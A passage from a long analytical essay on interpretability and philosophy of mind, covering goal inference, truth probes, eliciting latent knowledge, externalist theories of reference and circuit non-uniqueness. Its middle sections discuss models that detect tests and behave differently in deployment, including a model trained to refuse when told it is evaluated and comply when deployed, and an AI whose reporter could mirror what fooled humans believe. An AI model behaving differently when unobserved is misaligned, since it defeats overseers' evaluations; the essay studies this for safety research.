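| C (played) | 10% | −0.8 | 0.8 |

Either the player wants to win and has a terrible planner, which picks the move with the lowest expected reward, or it wants to lose and has an excellent planner, which picks the highest. The same reversal works for any agent. If we define the reversed planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. Offering the player a prize for losing wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the response to the prize is part of the policy, which both explanations already cover.

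An ordinary weak player sometimes finds good moves and sometimes wins, whereas someone who was good at losing would lose faster. So "wants to lose and plays well" is a poor description of the weak player, but other strange descriptions still fit. Perhaps the player wants only to make exactly the moves it makes. Formally, the reward R_π is 1 for the action the player takes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

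Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of it. Given the simplest pair that fits, a program can run the planner on the reward function to get π, and a few more lines turn π into the pair in which the player wants only to make its own moves. If the programming language can express these steps briefly, that empty explanation is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few symbols, so "wants to win" and "wants to lose" are almost equally simple.

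It is less certain whether the *right* explanation is also among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it isn't, because an accurate account of a person has to include a lot of detail about human biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture, and it could be false. If a brain really does run a planner on a reward function, the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour may do the same, and then the right pair would be about as short as any other. But it would only tie with the empty explanations and its own mirror image, so a preference for simplicity would still not select it.

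An assumption about which goals are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, can single out a person's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and infer that people must share many of them, since people often agree about what somebody else wants. A mistaken assumption can have serious consequences. They cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever a helper does, the person might have a goal for which the helper's shortfall is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

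### Inside the chess player

Now suppose the chess player is a neural network and researchers have trained a probe to read its forecast of the result. If the network forecasts a win just before a losing move, it has made a mistake, but if it forecasts a loss, it has chosen the move either despite the forecast or because of it. Chalmers proposes a *thought log*, a running list of a system's goals and judgements. In his example, a chess program wants to win, judges with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and makes that move. To understand why a player keeps losing, researchers would check the judgements in its log.

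Researchers could then test whether the forecast affects the network's play by overwriting the forecast for one move, changing it from a loss to a win. A network that is trying to win should then play that move more often, and one that is trying to lose should play it less often. The experiment would also help rule out some of the empty explanations. For example, a planner that ignores all rewards is in effect a table of positions and moves, so it contains no forecast to overwrite.

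The player in the table is a harder case, because it could forecast every result correctly and still pick move C. Suppose researchers find that the network computes a number V for each move, which rises with the chance of winning, and then picks the move with the lowest V. They could interpret V as a measure of what the network wants, which a perverse planner minimises, or equally well as a cost, which a sensible planner keeps low. Engineers use both conventions, and nothing in the weights labels V as one or the other.

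Deciding what the network wants then requires a theory of desire. Chalmers describes a common principle that a system wants an outcome, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. That principle implies that the network wants to lose. This seems right, since a desire to win that steers the network away from every win does nothing that desires do. But the principle is itself a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Internal evidence can distinguish a player that blunders from one that loses on purpose, which behaviour alone cannot do. Researchers also need the principle to rule out a player that knowingly acts against its own wishes every time.

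### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers face a more practical version of this problem when they try to tell whether a model is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues what they intend. They mostly judge this from its behaviour on tests. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers models that can detect signs of a test, such as the wording of the instructions. It proves that no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves the same way on those tests but differently elsewhere.

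The theorem assumes that both models are possible, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on that assumption. The result is a case of the test for recoverability, much like the program that adds correctly up to a million and then returns zero. Santos-Grueiro also explains why further testing may not help. If every test carries the same telltale sign, running more tests won't remove it.

In one simulation, an agent had to cross a grid containing pools of lava. Guardrails were always visible during testing but appeared only half the time in deployment. A cautious agent and an agent that took shortcuts when guardrails were sparse each failed in fewer than one in 10,000 test runs. In deployment, the cautious agent failed in 0.024 per cent of runs, while the other failed in 48 per cent.

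Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to output a label for "refuse" when its instructions said it was under evaluation and a label for "comply" when they said it was deployed. It did this perfectly on new requests. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9 per cent of cases. It usually gave no valid label, and under the reworded deployment instructions it chose "comply" once in 1,440 attempts. The switch therefore depended on particular wording. The experiment shows that a modern model can learn such a switch when the training data reward it. Santos-Grueiro takes this as a reply to the objection that training favours simpler models without a switch, but this model was explicitly taught the switch, so the result is little evidence of how often one would arise by accident.

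The same paper contains a result that is more encouraging for testers. Suppose a model is equally likely to be in a test or in deployment, and let I be the information its input carries about which one it is in, in nats (a unit based on natural logarithms). Then the probability of any action can differ between tests and deployment by at most √(2I). If I is zero, the model's overall behaviour cannot differ, because its input gives no clue about which setting it is in. If I is 0.005, the difference is at most √0.01, or ten percentage points. Realistic tests therefore limit how much a model can hide, although ten percentage points would be a great deal if the action were disastrous, and I is hard to estimate.

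Internal access can help because two models that behave differently on even one input must differ in their structure or weights. But it is hard to know which differences matter, since two safe models will also have different weights. Santos-Grueiro cautiously proposes recording internal states as well as outputs during tests. If two models produce the same answers by different computations, researchers can use those records to tell them apart. The paper does not claim that this would always work or that present tools are good enough. A model that switches its behaviour when tested has to detect the sign of a test during the test, so there should be some internal state to look for. Researchers could then alter that state and see whether the behaviour changes. But the model's activations might show no trace of what it would do in deployment until it is deployed.

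### A supervisor who sees only text

A month later, Mason and Anand (2026) reached a similar result about a different target in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They asked whether a supervisor who reads only a model's text can tell an honest answer from a plausible fabrication. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" The honest response is to report the conclusion if the study exists and to decline if it doesn't.

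They prove two theorems. The first is that a model that receives only the question responds with the same probabilities whether or not the study exists, so it can't both give the right answer more than half the time when the study exists and decline more than half the time when it doesn't. Looking inside the model would not remove this limit, because the model lacks the information to tell the two cases apart. The second theorem has the same form as Santos-Grueiro's. If checking an answer takes more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor sees the same text in both cases and gives the same reward, so training cannot teach the model to treat them differently. Adding more judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the last one passed on. The theorem doesn't apply to answers that the supervisor has the resources to check.

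Mason and Anand's remedy is to release more than the model's text. They tested four models with between four and eight billion parameters on 200 questions, half of them unanswerable. They scored each signal by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good answer above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guesswork. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so the models tended to express more confidence when they were making things up. *Entropy*, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, scored 0.757. With 30 per cent of the answers checked, accuracy rose from 75.8 per cent to 87.6 per cent when answer length determined which ones to check, and to 90.2 per cent when entropy did.

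The gain over counting words is small, and entropy fails on citations because the models invented these more confidently than they recalled real ones. The paper is also inconsistent about whether fabrications in general have low entropy or only invented citations do. The remedy doesn't require looking inside the model, either. The next-token probabilities are the network's output, from which a program draws one token at random, and a supervisor who could request the same continuation many times could estimate them from text alone. The experiment therefore supports releasing fuller outputs, but it doesn't show what activations would add.

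### Probes for truth

A model's activations may reveal what it represents as true even when its text is false. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues tested this by training a probe without labelling which statements were true. They relied instead on logical consistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one.

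Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, x⁺ ending in "Yes" and x⁻ ending in "No". A probe p reads the model's activations for each text and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over many questions:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two numbers add up to one. The second discourages the probe from answering one half to everything.

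Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can pass this test without detecting truth. For any yes-or-no property of questions, such as having an even number of letters, let h be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the rest. A probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes the first term [h − h]², which is zero. The second term is also zero, because either h or 1 − h is always zero. In this example, the probe gets a perfect score while detecting only whether the number of letters is even. Even a probe that has found truth could have its labels reversed, because exchanging "true" and "false" does not change the score. Burns and colleagues decided which output meant "true" by comparing the probe with known answers.

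The theorem shows that such a probe could exist, but not that a simple probe can compute the property from the activations or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. They asked the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels now did no better than chance on the reviews. Many of the probes had learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, a character called Alice gave an opinion of each review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another, the prompt merely explained that Alice always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave Alice's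 wrong answers about companies, although they differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

Probes trained with correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the information was in the activations, but nothing made the other methods select it over something more prominent. Farquhar and colleagues point out that even the Alice result has more than one explanation, since the probe may have followed Alice's opinion or may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

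A better consistency test might exclude features that track bananas and sheds, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it would exclude those that track other people's beliefs, which are also roughly consistent. Burns had suggested that a model might contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and identify the one for the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people think helps a model predict text from the internet.

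### Eliciting latent knowledge

Before this method existed, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described the general problem in a December 2021 report titled *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with the cameras so that the diamond seems to be in place, but the AI's internal states might still reflect the theft. The researchers asked how to train a *reporter*, another system that reads those states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

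People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. One possible reporter translates what the AI knows, while another predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If all the training answers are correct, both reporters match them. The two disagree only when the video would fool a person, and people have no reliable answers to train on in those cases. Full access to the AI's internals doesn't remove this ambiguity, because it comes from the training labels.

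Researchers have since made progress on the narrower task of finding directions in activations that separate statements people know to be true from those they know to be false. Friedman and Duede (2026) review this work in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on affirmative statements, and Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that it failed on negated ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found a direction in larger models that carried over from one set of statements to another, and they intervened to make a model treat a false statement as true. Lennart Bürger and colleagues concluded that there are two directions, one for truth in general and one that also depends on whether a statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could fail to separate the two, which would explain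 the earlier failure.

Chalmers describes a method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that reads whole propositions from a model's activations. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country. Together they produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". This method comes closer to a thought log than a single truth direction does, because it doesn't require training a separate probe for every proposition.

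These advances don't solve the problem of the vault. Friedman and Duede observe that a probe trained on true statements might instead be detecting what is reasonable or what experts widely believe, because the labels would be nearly the same. To tell these apart, researchers need questions on which the model is right and the experts are wrong, and an independent way to establish that. They could create such cases by giving a model information that they withhold from the people who label the answers, but success on these cases would still have to carry over to knowledge that researchers didn't supply.

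### Whether behaviour should come first

Friedman and Duede think the problem extends beyond individual probes. They consider methods that look for beliefs, desires and intentions inside a model too fragile, because these methods examine internal states in too few situations. They want interpretability to start from behaviour in a wide range of settings.

Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial without believing in it. Both states guide what the lawyer says, and both have to be fairly consistent, so a probe trained on true and false statements could respond to either. Telling them apart requires changing the situation, because beliefs should follow the evidence and stay the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake.

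They also borrow an example from neuroscience. Some fish find objects in the dark using an electric field. Biologists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body, but they did not realise that such signals were mostly communication, and that prey produced much narrower ones, until they watched the fish hunt. When they tried narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

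Friedman and Duede cite an experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues as an example for AI research to follow. The experimenters asked language models for their views, for example on banning single-use plastics, and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated the subject or read about it, their stated views often changed, and so did their choices. The experimenters could observe these changes without looking inside the models.

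One answer to Friedman and Duede is that their objection counts against any narrow experiment, whatever it measures. Researchers can read a model's activations while they raise the stakes or change the evidence. Friedman and Duede would probably welcome this, since they want to combine internal tools with behavioural tests.

Friedman and Duede's insistence that researchers should rely mainly on behaviour is harder to defend. They acknowledge that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it, and that results from one setting may not carry over to another. They regard the second point as a healthy reason to proceed in small steps. But Santos-Grueiro's theorem applies even to varied tests, so long as the model can recognise them as tests. The utensils experiment similarly can't distinguish a model whose beliefs have changed from one that is going along with the last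 thing it read. They reply that researchers can report the results without mentioning beliefs. That is true, and such reports are enough to predict what models will do in similar conversations, but they aren't enough to detect a lie, because a lie is a difference between what a speaker says and believes.

Their argument is stronger about where the labels for internal states come from. Consider the probe that read the chess network's forecast. Researchers had to train it on positions with known results, and then check in ordinary games that the network's moves depended on the number the probe read. Without that work, the researchers would have had a number that rose and fell during play and no reason to call it a forecast.

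## Whether reference can be read from the internals alone

Researchers could call one of the chess network's numbers a forecast because they already knew how the games had ended. To say what a word such as "water" refers to, they would need to know about the liquid in rivers and taps. Putnam argued in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that examining a speaker's internals, however thoroughly, cannot replace this knowledge.

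### Twin Earth

Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that looks exactly like ours and whose people speak what sounds like English. The clear liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O. Nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet, so a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth believe all the same things about what they drink. Putnam held that they nevertheless refer to different liquids when they say "water". Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) defend this judgement in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. People on Earth can truly say that Twin Earth has no water, only something that looks like it. The chemists who found that water was H₂O made a discovery about water without changing what the word meant.

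The human version has a small flaw, because human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two speakers would differ inside. Neural networks avoid this problem. Suppose people on both planets wrote the same texts before they knew any chemistry, and a developer on each planet later trains a network on those texts from the same starting values. The two networks will have the same weights, the same activations on every prompt, and the same response to every intervention. If Putnam is right, "water" still refers to H₂O in one network's output and to XYZ in the other's.

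Let E be everything anyone could learn by examining a network's inputs, outputs and internals, and let T be the referent of "water". For these two networks, s and s′,

E(s) = E(s′), but T(s) = H₂O and T(s′) = XYZ.

By the recoverability test, then, the word's referent can't be recovered from the internals alone. The internals underdetermine the referent, but it isn't indeterminate, because the word refers to something definite in each case. An interpreter who knew which planet the texts came from could identify it.

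Copying a file produces two identical networks, so the argument depends mainly on externalism, the view that what a word or internal state refers to depends partly on its surroundings or its past. Someone who rejects externalism about "water" has to say that the word refers to the same thing on both planets, perhaps to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills rivers, whatever its chemistry.

That answer fits an older theory, usually credited to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell, on which a word refers to whatever fits the description speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke objected that people often have the wrong description. In Mandelkern and Linzen's version of the objection, a student, Luke, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which states that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Gödel actually proved it. If the description fixed the reference, Luke would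 be saying something true about Gödel when he repeated the sentence, but most people judge that he is saying something false about Peano.

Defenders of descriptions have replies, but even if they are right, an interpreter could seldom read reference from the weights. "The clear liquid around here" fits H₂O on one planet and XYZ on the other. Even without "here", a description such as "the first person to prove arithmetic incomplete" leaves the interpreter to find out who fits it. One could reject externalism more thoroughly by giving up reference as the target. According to Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025), Giosue Baggio and Elliot Murphy do this. They doubt that externalism works as a general account, and they credit language models only with a grasp of how words relate to one another. An interpreter might well find those relations inside a network, but they are not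 reference.

### Theories that bring in wider evidence

In Kripke's account, a name refers through a chain of speakers rather than through a description. Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* divides the account into two steps. First, someone fixes what the name refers to, either by pointing at the thing in a sort of baptism or by describing it. Then the name spreads, as each new speaker picks it up from someone who already uses it and intends to refer to the same thing. In Kripke's example, a person who has heard of Richard Feynman only as a famous physicist, and would have trouble telling him from Murray Gell-Mann, still refers to Feynman if the chain leads back to him. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. To apply this theory, an interpreter needs to know where the chain began and whether each link preserved the reference, but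 the last speaker may not remember where they heard the name.

Reference sometimes shifts without anyone intending it. Partly for this reason, Gareth Evans proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information that speakers associate with it. An interpreter might find the information inside a speaker or a network, but would have to look elsewhere for its source.

Informational theories, which philosophers associate with Fred Dretske, hold that a state represents, roughly, whatever it reliably varies with, as smoke carries information about fire. On this view, some cells in the visual cortex represent edges because they fire when an edge appears in view. Showing such a correlation requires evidence about the world as well as a recording of the internal states. A language model's inputs are text, so a "cat" feature will vary more closely with the word "cat" than with any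 animal, and correlation alone doesn't show which of the two it represents. Simple correlation also can't explain how a state could misrepresent something. If a cell fires at both edges and illusions of edges, it represents "edge or illusion of an edge", so firing at an illusion doesn't count as an error.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander used history to explain how a representation can be wrong. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is its function. Natural selection likewise favoured cells in the visual cortex because they responded to edges, so detecting edges is their function. These cells also fire in response to Kanizsa's triangle, a drawing in which people see edges that nobody drew, and so they misrepresent what is there. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, explain that learning can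 also give a state a function, if training preserves the state because of what it responds to. An interpreter would then need to know what the training favoured and why.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate a consequence of this theory with a thought experiment they call "Swamp LLM", in which an untrained network's random starting weights happen to match a trained network's exactly. They hold that the untrained network's states refer to nothing because no process selected them for anything, although even brief training would begin to change that. The two networks could run side by side and serve the same users. So if the theory is right, someone who knew all of a network's weights and everything about its present surroundings might still be unable to tell what its states represent.

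### Whether language models' words refer

Even philosophers who accept externalism disagree about whether a language model's words refer to anything. Søgaard sorts the published answers into five positions. The positions differ on whether a model has inferential meaning, which concerns relations between words (buying a car implies buying a vehicle), and on whether its words also refer to things. The table's last column adds where an interpreter would have to look for the referents.

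| Position | Inferential meaning | Reference | Where to look for referents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Nowhere |
| Inference only | Yes | No | Nowhere |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes, because the network's internal map resembles the world | The internals and an independent map of the world |
| Chains of use | Yes | Yes, because the words in the training text already referred | The origins of the training text |
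| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | The record of that training |

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended "syntax only" by imagining a clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and eventually takes over one side of the conversation. They argued that the octopus would still not know what "coconut" means. Søgaard replies that language models must have at least inferential meaning, because they draw correct inferences about texts they have never seen and are too small to have memorised most of their training data. He suspects that defenders of "syntax only" would accept this if pressed. He combines an internal map, which suits colour words, with chains of use, which suit names. Whether a matching structure could ever determine what a state is about is a separate dispute.

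Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word can refer to something through a chain of earlier uses that leads back to it. Suppose that ants at a picnic trace the sentence about Peano in the sand. They have said nothing, but Luke, who sends the same sentence as a text message, has said something false. Luke knows next to nothing about Peano, so knowledge can't explain the difference. The difference is that his word has a history leading back to Peano and the ants' pattern doesn't. A language model's training text has such a history too, whether or not the model has any access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a chamber where his only contact with anyone is through a text screen. If Izzy learned to write sensible messages about Peano, most people would say that he was referring to Peano.

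They allow that a speaker may need at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether a model can have one.

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply in the same journal, Ostertag argues that a word's history is not enough to determine what it refers to, even when humans use it. On Ostertag's view, an explanation of why something happened has to identify what made the difference. The history of "water" involves H₂O and not XYZ, which explains why the word refers to H₂O rather than XYZ. It doesn't explain why the word refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every sample of water that anyone named also contained oxygen. Ostertag considers whether ordinary speakers might defer to chemists, who reserve the word for pure samples of H₂O, but chemists' usage varies too. A chemist who asks for more water for a warm bath uses the word more loosely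 than one running an isotope-sensitive experiment.

Quine's rabbit example raises the same difficulty for causal theories, since whatever a rabbit causes, a stage of the rabbit causes too. The difficulty affects human words as much as a model's, so something else must make our word "water" refer to water, perhaps what early speakers meant to name. But that concerns how a word first gets its referent. Luke borrowed the name "Peano" without having to fix its reference again, and a model could presumably do the same. The oxygen objection therefore shows that Mandelkern and Linzen's account of reference is incomplete, but not that models can't inherit reference.

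Ostertag's other objection is more damaging because it concerns whether models can borrow reference at all. Kripke thought that each new speaker must intend to keep the reference the name already had. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other speakers, but doubts that either is true.

Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they can refer without them. Kripke required an intention in order to rule out cases like the aardvark, but an intention is only one way to do that. People usually say a name automatically, without any intention about its reference, and they still refer as long as they have not decided to use it differently. Something must ensure that the reference stays the same when a speaker first picks up a name. Koch argues that a model's design ensures this, because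 developers build models to use words as they are used in the training texts.

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, objects that training treats texts only as data about which words follow which. Someone could count how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, and the count would be the same whether or not either writer meant anything. The essay argues instead that a model's sentences are true or false because its designers built it to produce true ones. A thermostat that displays "70.3 F" likewise states a truth without having any intentions.

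The comparison with counting is weak. What a network learns about "Paris" depends on what people wrote about Paris, and they wrote much of it because it was true. The essay grants that training gives a network an implicit semantics. Part of its case also relies on ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is poor evidence. But it has a good example of reference without anyone having the referent in mind. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account and receive automatic messages from their bank. The "Samuel" in each message refers to one of them, although no employee was thinking of either. An interpreter could find out which one by checking the bank's records, but not by studying the message.

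Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think the problem is not limited to names. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a bat, the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat, and they conclude that her intention determined what the word meant. They extend the point to all words. "Boot" can mean part of a car in British English but not in Canadian English, and only a speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. They argue that language models lack such intentions, so nothing determines what their outputs mean.

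Internal access is useful here. Mandelkern and Linzen discuss "kiwi", which can mean a bird or a fruit, and cite work by Andy Coenen and colleagues showing that the language model BERT's activations for an ambiguous word form separate clusters, one for each sense. If a model's state when it writes "bat" belongs with the animal uses and affects what it writes next, then the state plays at least part of the role that Sita's intention played in choosing the word's sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that a cluster is not an intention, but they would then need to explain why the difference matters for choosing between two senses that human speakers have already established. If they are right all the same, better evidence could not reveal what a language model's words refer to, because there would be no such fact.

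### What training selects for

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever made an externalist case about AI in their 2021 book, *Making AI Intelligible*. They thought that existing theories of reference were modelled too closely on human beings and needed adapting. One of their examples, as Søgaard describes it, is a network that estimates risk. People label each training case "high risk" or "low risk", a scoring function compares the network's output with the label, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. On the externalist view, these outside events help to determine what the network's output means. The example can be adapted to give another pair for the test. Suppose that one team labels customers by risk of fraud and another by risk of default, and that the labels agree on every case. The resulting networks could be identical, yet "high risk" would mean something different in each.

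Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the idea to chatbots. After learning to predict text, a chatbot usually goes through preference tuning, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If people prefer the more accurate answer, training will strengthen internal states that help the model get facts right. Those states then have the function of tracking the world, and they fail at it when the model is wrong, much as a cell fails when it responds to an illusory edge. Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that such a minor stage of training could hardly make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states refer does not depend on how impressive the system is, since simple animals have states that refer.

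A harder problem is that judges can reward only what they believe to be accurate. If they share a mistake, training will favour states that track the mistake. Their choices are then compatible with the states having either of two functions, tracking the facts or tracking what the judges would accept, much as the training answers in the vault example fitted two different reporters. To tell which function the states have, an interpreter would have to know how the judges reached their verdicts, and especially whether they checked the facts.

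Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that predicting text can be enough for reference in some domains. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a network with limited capacity does better to track the situation than to memorise sentences. The Othello network learned to represent the board because that helped it predict legal moves. But another game with the same structure could have produced the same transcripts, and the same weights would then have tracked that game instead.

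On this account, cameras and robot bodies don't guarantee reference. In SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but the developers didn't train the model on the robot's successes and failures, so the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's words refer to.

### Identical copies with different meanings

Søgaard finds one consequence of such views absurd. Suppose a developer puts a language model through feedback training, but the model already performs so well that no weight changes. If only chatbots refer, the chatbot's words refer and the original model's don't, although their weights are identical. If people then shared copies of both online, some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, depending on which file they came from.

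This objection is strong if the subject is understanding, because understanding seems to be an ability and identical systems should have the same abilities. It is much weaker against externalism about reference, since there is nothing absurd about two identical thermostats registering the temperatures of different rooms.

In Søgaard's other example, two models trained on the same text from different starting values both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One does so because it associates slamming with doors, the other because it associates Benny with doors. Their words have the same history, so that history can't distinguish the two models, and only internal access would reveal the difference.

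### Three ways to accommodate externalism

One of three ways Chalmers suggests for interpretability to handle reference is to give the interpreter facts about the environment along with the network. He notes that it is hard to specify in advance which facts will matter, and that some may be unknown. The interpretation also then depends on more than the network file, so someone who moves the network to a new environment may have to interpret it again.

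Another is to settle for narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal state, and leave aside wide content, which depends on its surroundings as well. One common way to think of narrow content is as a rule f that takes surroundings and gives a referent:

f(Earth) = H₂O and f(Twin Earth) = XYZ.

The twin networks differ only in where they apply their shared rule. Chalmers thinks a description such as "the clear liquid around here" usually explains behaviour about as well as "water" does.

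For safety, the loss can be larger. Two copies of an AI agent might both plan to delete "the customer database", one connected to a disposable test copy and the other to the live records. Their internal states and the narrow content of their plans may be identical, but only the second agent's plan would do damage. Narrow content is also hard to state, because the reference of words like "clear" and "liquid" needs explaining too. If we replace each word with its role inside the network, we are left with a pattern of relations, and the permutation proof shows that many assignments of objects can fit such a pattern.

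Chalmers's remaining option is to use environmental facts where they are available and narrower descriptions elsewhere. Researchers would probably do this in practice, but a thought log would then contain two kinds of entry. Unless the log marked which was which, a reader couldn't tell whether "the customer database" and "the database I am connected to" referred to the same database.

### The facts an interpreter would need

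If a model inherits reference from its training text, an interpreter needs little outside information to say what its ordinary words refer to. An English speaker can say that the model's word "Peano" refers to Peano without knowing who named him, as long as they know that the text came from the community in which they learned the name. An interpreter on Twin Earth could do the same with "water" and be right, without having heard of XYZ. Twin Earth therefore shows a limit on what weights can reveal, but for most words an interpreter can overcome it by knowing roughly which community the text came from, which is easy to find out.

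That shortcut requires a shared word, and many internal features have none. To decide what such a feature refers to, an interpreter might need to know which training examples shaped it and what they were about. Developers can record this for their own models, but most commercial developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't get it. Some of the data also comes from anonymous authors or other language models. When a model wrote the text, the chain of reference depends on whether models can pass reference on.

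Feedback training requires other records: the instructions the judges received, and whether they checked the answers or relied on impressions. A developer can preserve the instructions and the verdicts, but nobody can later recover what a judge was thinking.

Facts about deployment are easier to obtain. Whoever runs an agent can record which database, account or machine each name in its instructions stands for. What a name stands for can change after researchers have examined the model, so the record has to be made when the agent is used. Lost training records are a worse problem, because the weights may not show which of several possible histories produced them.

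## Whether a network has a single correct circuit

When researchers have looked for every explanation of a network's algorithm that passes the field's usual tests, instead of stopping at the first, they have nearly always found more than one. This is more surprising than the fact that the weights can fail to determine what a word refers to, which depends partly on things outside the network. The steps a network takes all happen inside it, so one might expect its weights and activations to show which algorithm it runs, just as seeing the intermediate values was enough to tell the loop from the formula for adding up whole numbers.

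### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, A and B, each of which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. We can compute it as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", or as "(A and not B) or (B and not A)".

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
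| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ. When exactly one input is 1, the first formula's values (third and fourth columns) are the same whichever input it is. The second formula's values (fifth and sixth columns) distinguish those two cases, but are the same when both inputs are 0 as when both are 1. Anyone who could read the intermediate values in an electronic circuit could therefore tell which formula it used.

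Neurons are harder to interpret than logic gates because their activations can take many values, not just 0 and 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is high when both inputs are 0, middling when one of them is 1, and low when both are 1. To treat the neuron as a logic gate, we have to choose a cut-off above which its activation counts as 1. The neuron computes "not both" if the cut-off is between the low and middle values, and "neither" if it is between the middle and high values.

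### An exhaustive search in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible explanation. Their first example computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They tested the two strategies researchers use to explain a network.

One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tried every combination of neurons and connections, and kept each one that computed exclusive-or perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then searched each remaining circuit layer by layer for a logic gate that matched each neuron. They accepted an interpretation if it was consistent, meaning that running the network and then translating its activations into 0s and 1s gave the same result as translating first and then applying the gates.

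The other strategy is to choose an algorithm and then look for it in the network, testing each proposed location with interventions. Suppose we think certain neurons hold the value of "A and B" in the first formula. When both inputs are 1, the network outputs 0. We run it on those inputs again, but overwrite those neurons with the activations they had when only B was 1. In the formula, the same change sets "A and B" to 0 and leaves "A or B" at 1, so the output becomes 1, and the network's output should too. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues accepted only perfect scores.

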